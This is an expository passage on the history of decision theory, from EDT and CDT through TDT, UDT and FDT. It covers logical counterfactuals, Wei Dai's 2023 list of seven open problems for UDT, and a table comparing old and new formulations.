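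This rewording is hard to trace to a single discovery. Drescher's digit-of-π example had shown that TDT needed a definition of when one computation depends on another. The FDT slogan doesn't mention dependence, but the theory still needs to specify which parts of the world depend on the function. It also needs a way to tell which function a physical object computes, as MacAskill's calculator example shows.

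### What happened to the mathematical intuition

In 2009 Dai treated the "mathematical intuition", M, as a placeholder for a subroutine that someone else might eventually supply. His 2010 repair still didn't specify how M worked. In 2011 Slepnev replaced M with formal proof, but this approach covered only a narrow range of problems.

By 2015 theorists were treating the missing subroutine as a research problem. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that evaluating acts requires a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning, but "that theory does not yet exist". They thought this was a problem for decision theory as a whole, because EDT and CDT also rely on unsatisfactory accounts of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

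Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They showed that M had combined this task with a second one, determining what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return. An agent can do the first task well and still take $5 forever because of a false belief about what would happen if it took $10.

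### Dai's reassessment

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have been more interested to hear that this line of work had uncovered many new problems, where before there had been one major one, the dispute between EDT and CDT. He listed seven:

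- People seem to have indexical values, meaning that they care about what happens to *me*, *here* or *now*. UDT has no place for these.
- Agents may race to commit themselves first, and the race extends to how far each has reasoned. It isn't clear how an agent could choose a policy without being influenced by its own calculations.
- Theorists disagree about what an agent should infer from the fact that it exists or from its place in the world. UDT turns these disagreements into differences in preferences, but it isn't clear that this is right, or where the preferences would come from.
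- A few CDT agents can do better than the TDT or UDT agents around them.
- Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT agents have their own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, and people don't. It is unclear how people should reason about the logical links between their choices and other people's.
- Nobody has settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

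The first problem comes from Dai's definition of the utility function, which assigns numbers to complete histories of programs. A history can record that one copy of an agent is warm and another is cold, but not which of them is "me". Someone can say in words that people should pursue what they value without noticing this limitation.

Dai says indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would want to change them. Suppose a selfish woman knows that someone will copy her tonight, and that one copy will wake in a warm room and the other in a cold one. A blanket in the warm room is worth 1 to the copy there and would be worth 5 to the copy in the cold room. Before the copying, if she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either, she wants the warm copy to give the blanket to the cold one, but the warm copy will want to keep it. If she could change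 her values before the copying, she would make the copies care about each other.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post had given a numerical version of the fourth problem. Two programs run TDT, and you submit a third, whose code they can see. Pairs of programs then play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they have. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

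If you submit a CDT program, a TDT program calculates that it has a 50% chance of facing the other TDT program, which will act as it does, and a 50% chance of facing yours, which will defect. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. Your program defects and gets 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and you get 5. So even someone who follows TDT would submit a CDT program.

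Yudkowsky replied that the example might fall outside the problems TDT was meant for, because the other programs respond to how your program decides as well as what it decides. He also wondered whether the two TDT programs might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, to discourage people from doing so. That raises the question of which side settles its strategy first. He called this an open problem, and it is close to the second item on Dai's list.

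Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems, though he had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then and wasn't certain that his list was complete. This is one person's judgment, but Dai is well placed to criticize UDT because he invented it. The problems also differ in kind. The last is a missing step that prevents anyone from applying the theory fully, while the success of CDT agents is an unintended consequence that a supporter of UDT could accept.

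### Old and new wordings

Recent papers tend to state the conditions that earlier slogans left out. In 2025, for example, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport limited their basic results on trust to agents that maximise expected utility, and Meulemans and colleagues made their "grain of uncertainty" an explicit requirement.

The table compares the main wordings with their successors, including changes described in earlier sections.

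| Old wording | Finding | New wording | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, 1965: choose the act with the highest expected utility, given that you perform it | In Newcomb's problem this favours one box, which Jeffrey thought was wrong | 1983: choose an act that still looks best once you suppose you have decided on it | What to do if no act passes, or several do |
| EDT, 1983: choose a ratifiable act | The test breaks down in some cases, such as the clone's | About 1999: use the 1965 rule, but only for genuine decisions | What to do when facing a Newcomb problem |
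| CDT: choose the act with the best expected effects | In Egan's cases, the best act changes as the agent deliberates | Joyce: act on this ranking only when your probabilities reflect all the freely available evidence | Which probabilities to hold fixed while deliberating, and how to break ties |
| UDT1: return the best output for the input you receive | Two copies that need to choose differently may choose the same option | UDT1.1: choose the best policy, then follow it | What would follow from a policy that the agent doesn't have |
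| Proof-based agents: do what you can prove is best | An agent can take $5 because of a spurious proof | Do the same, but first perform any act that you can prove you won't perform | How to construct counterfactuals in general, especially with probabilities |
| TDT: choose as though controlling the output of your computation | "Depends on" has no satisfactory definition, as the digit of π shows | FDT: choose as though setting the output of a mathematical function | What depends on the function, and what would follow if it returned something else |
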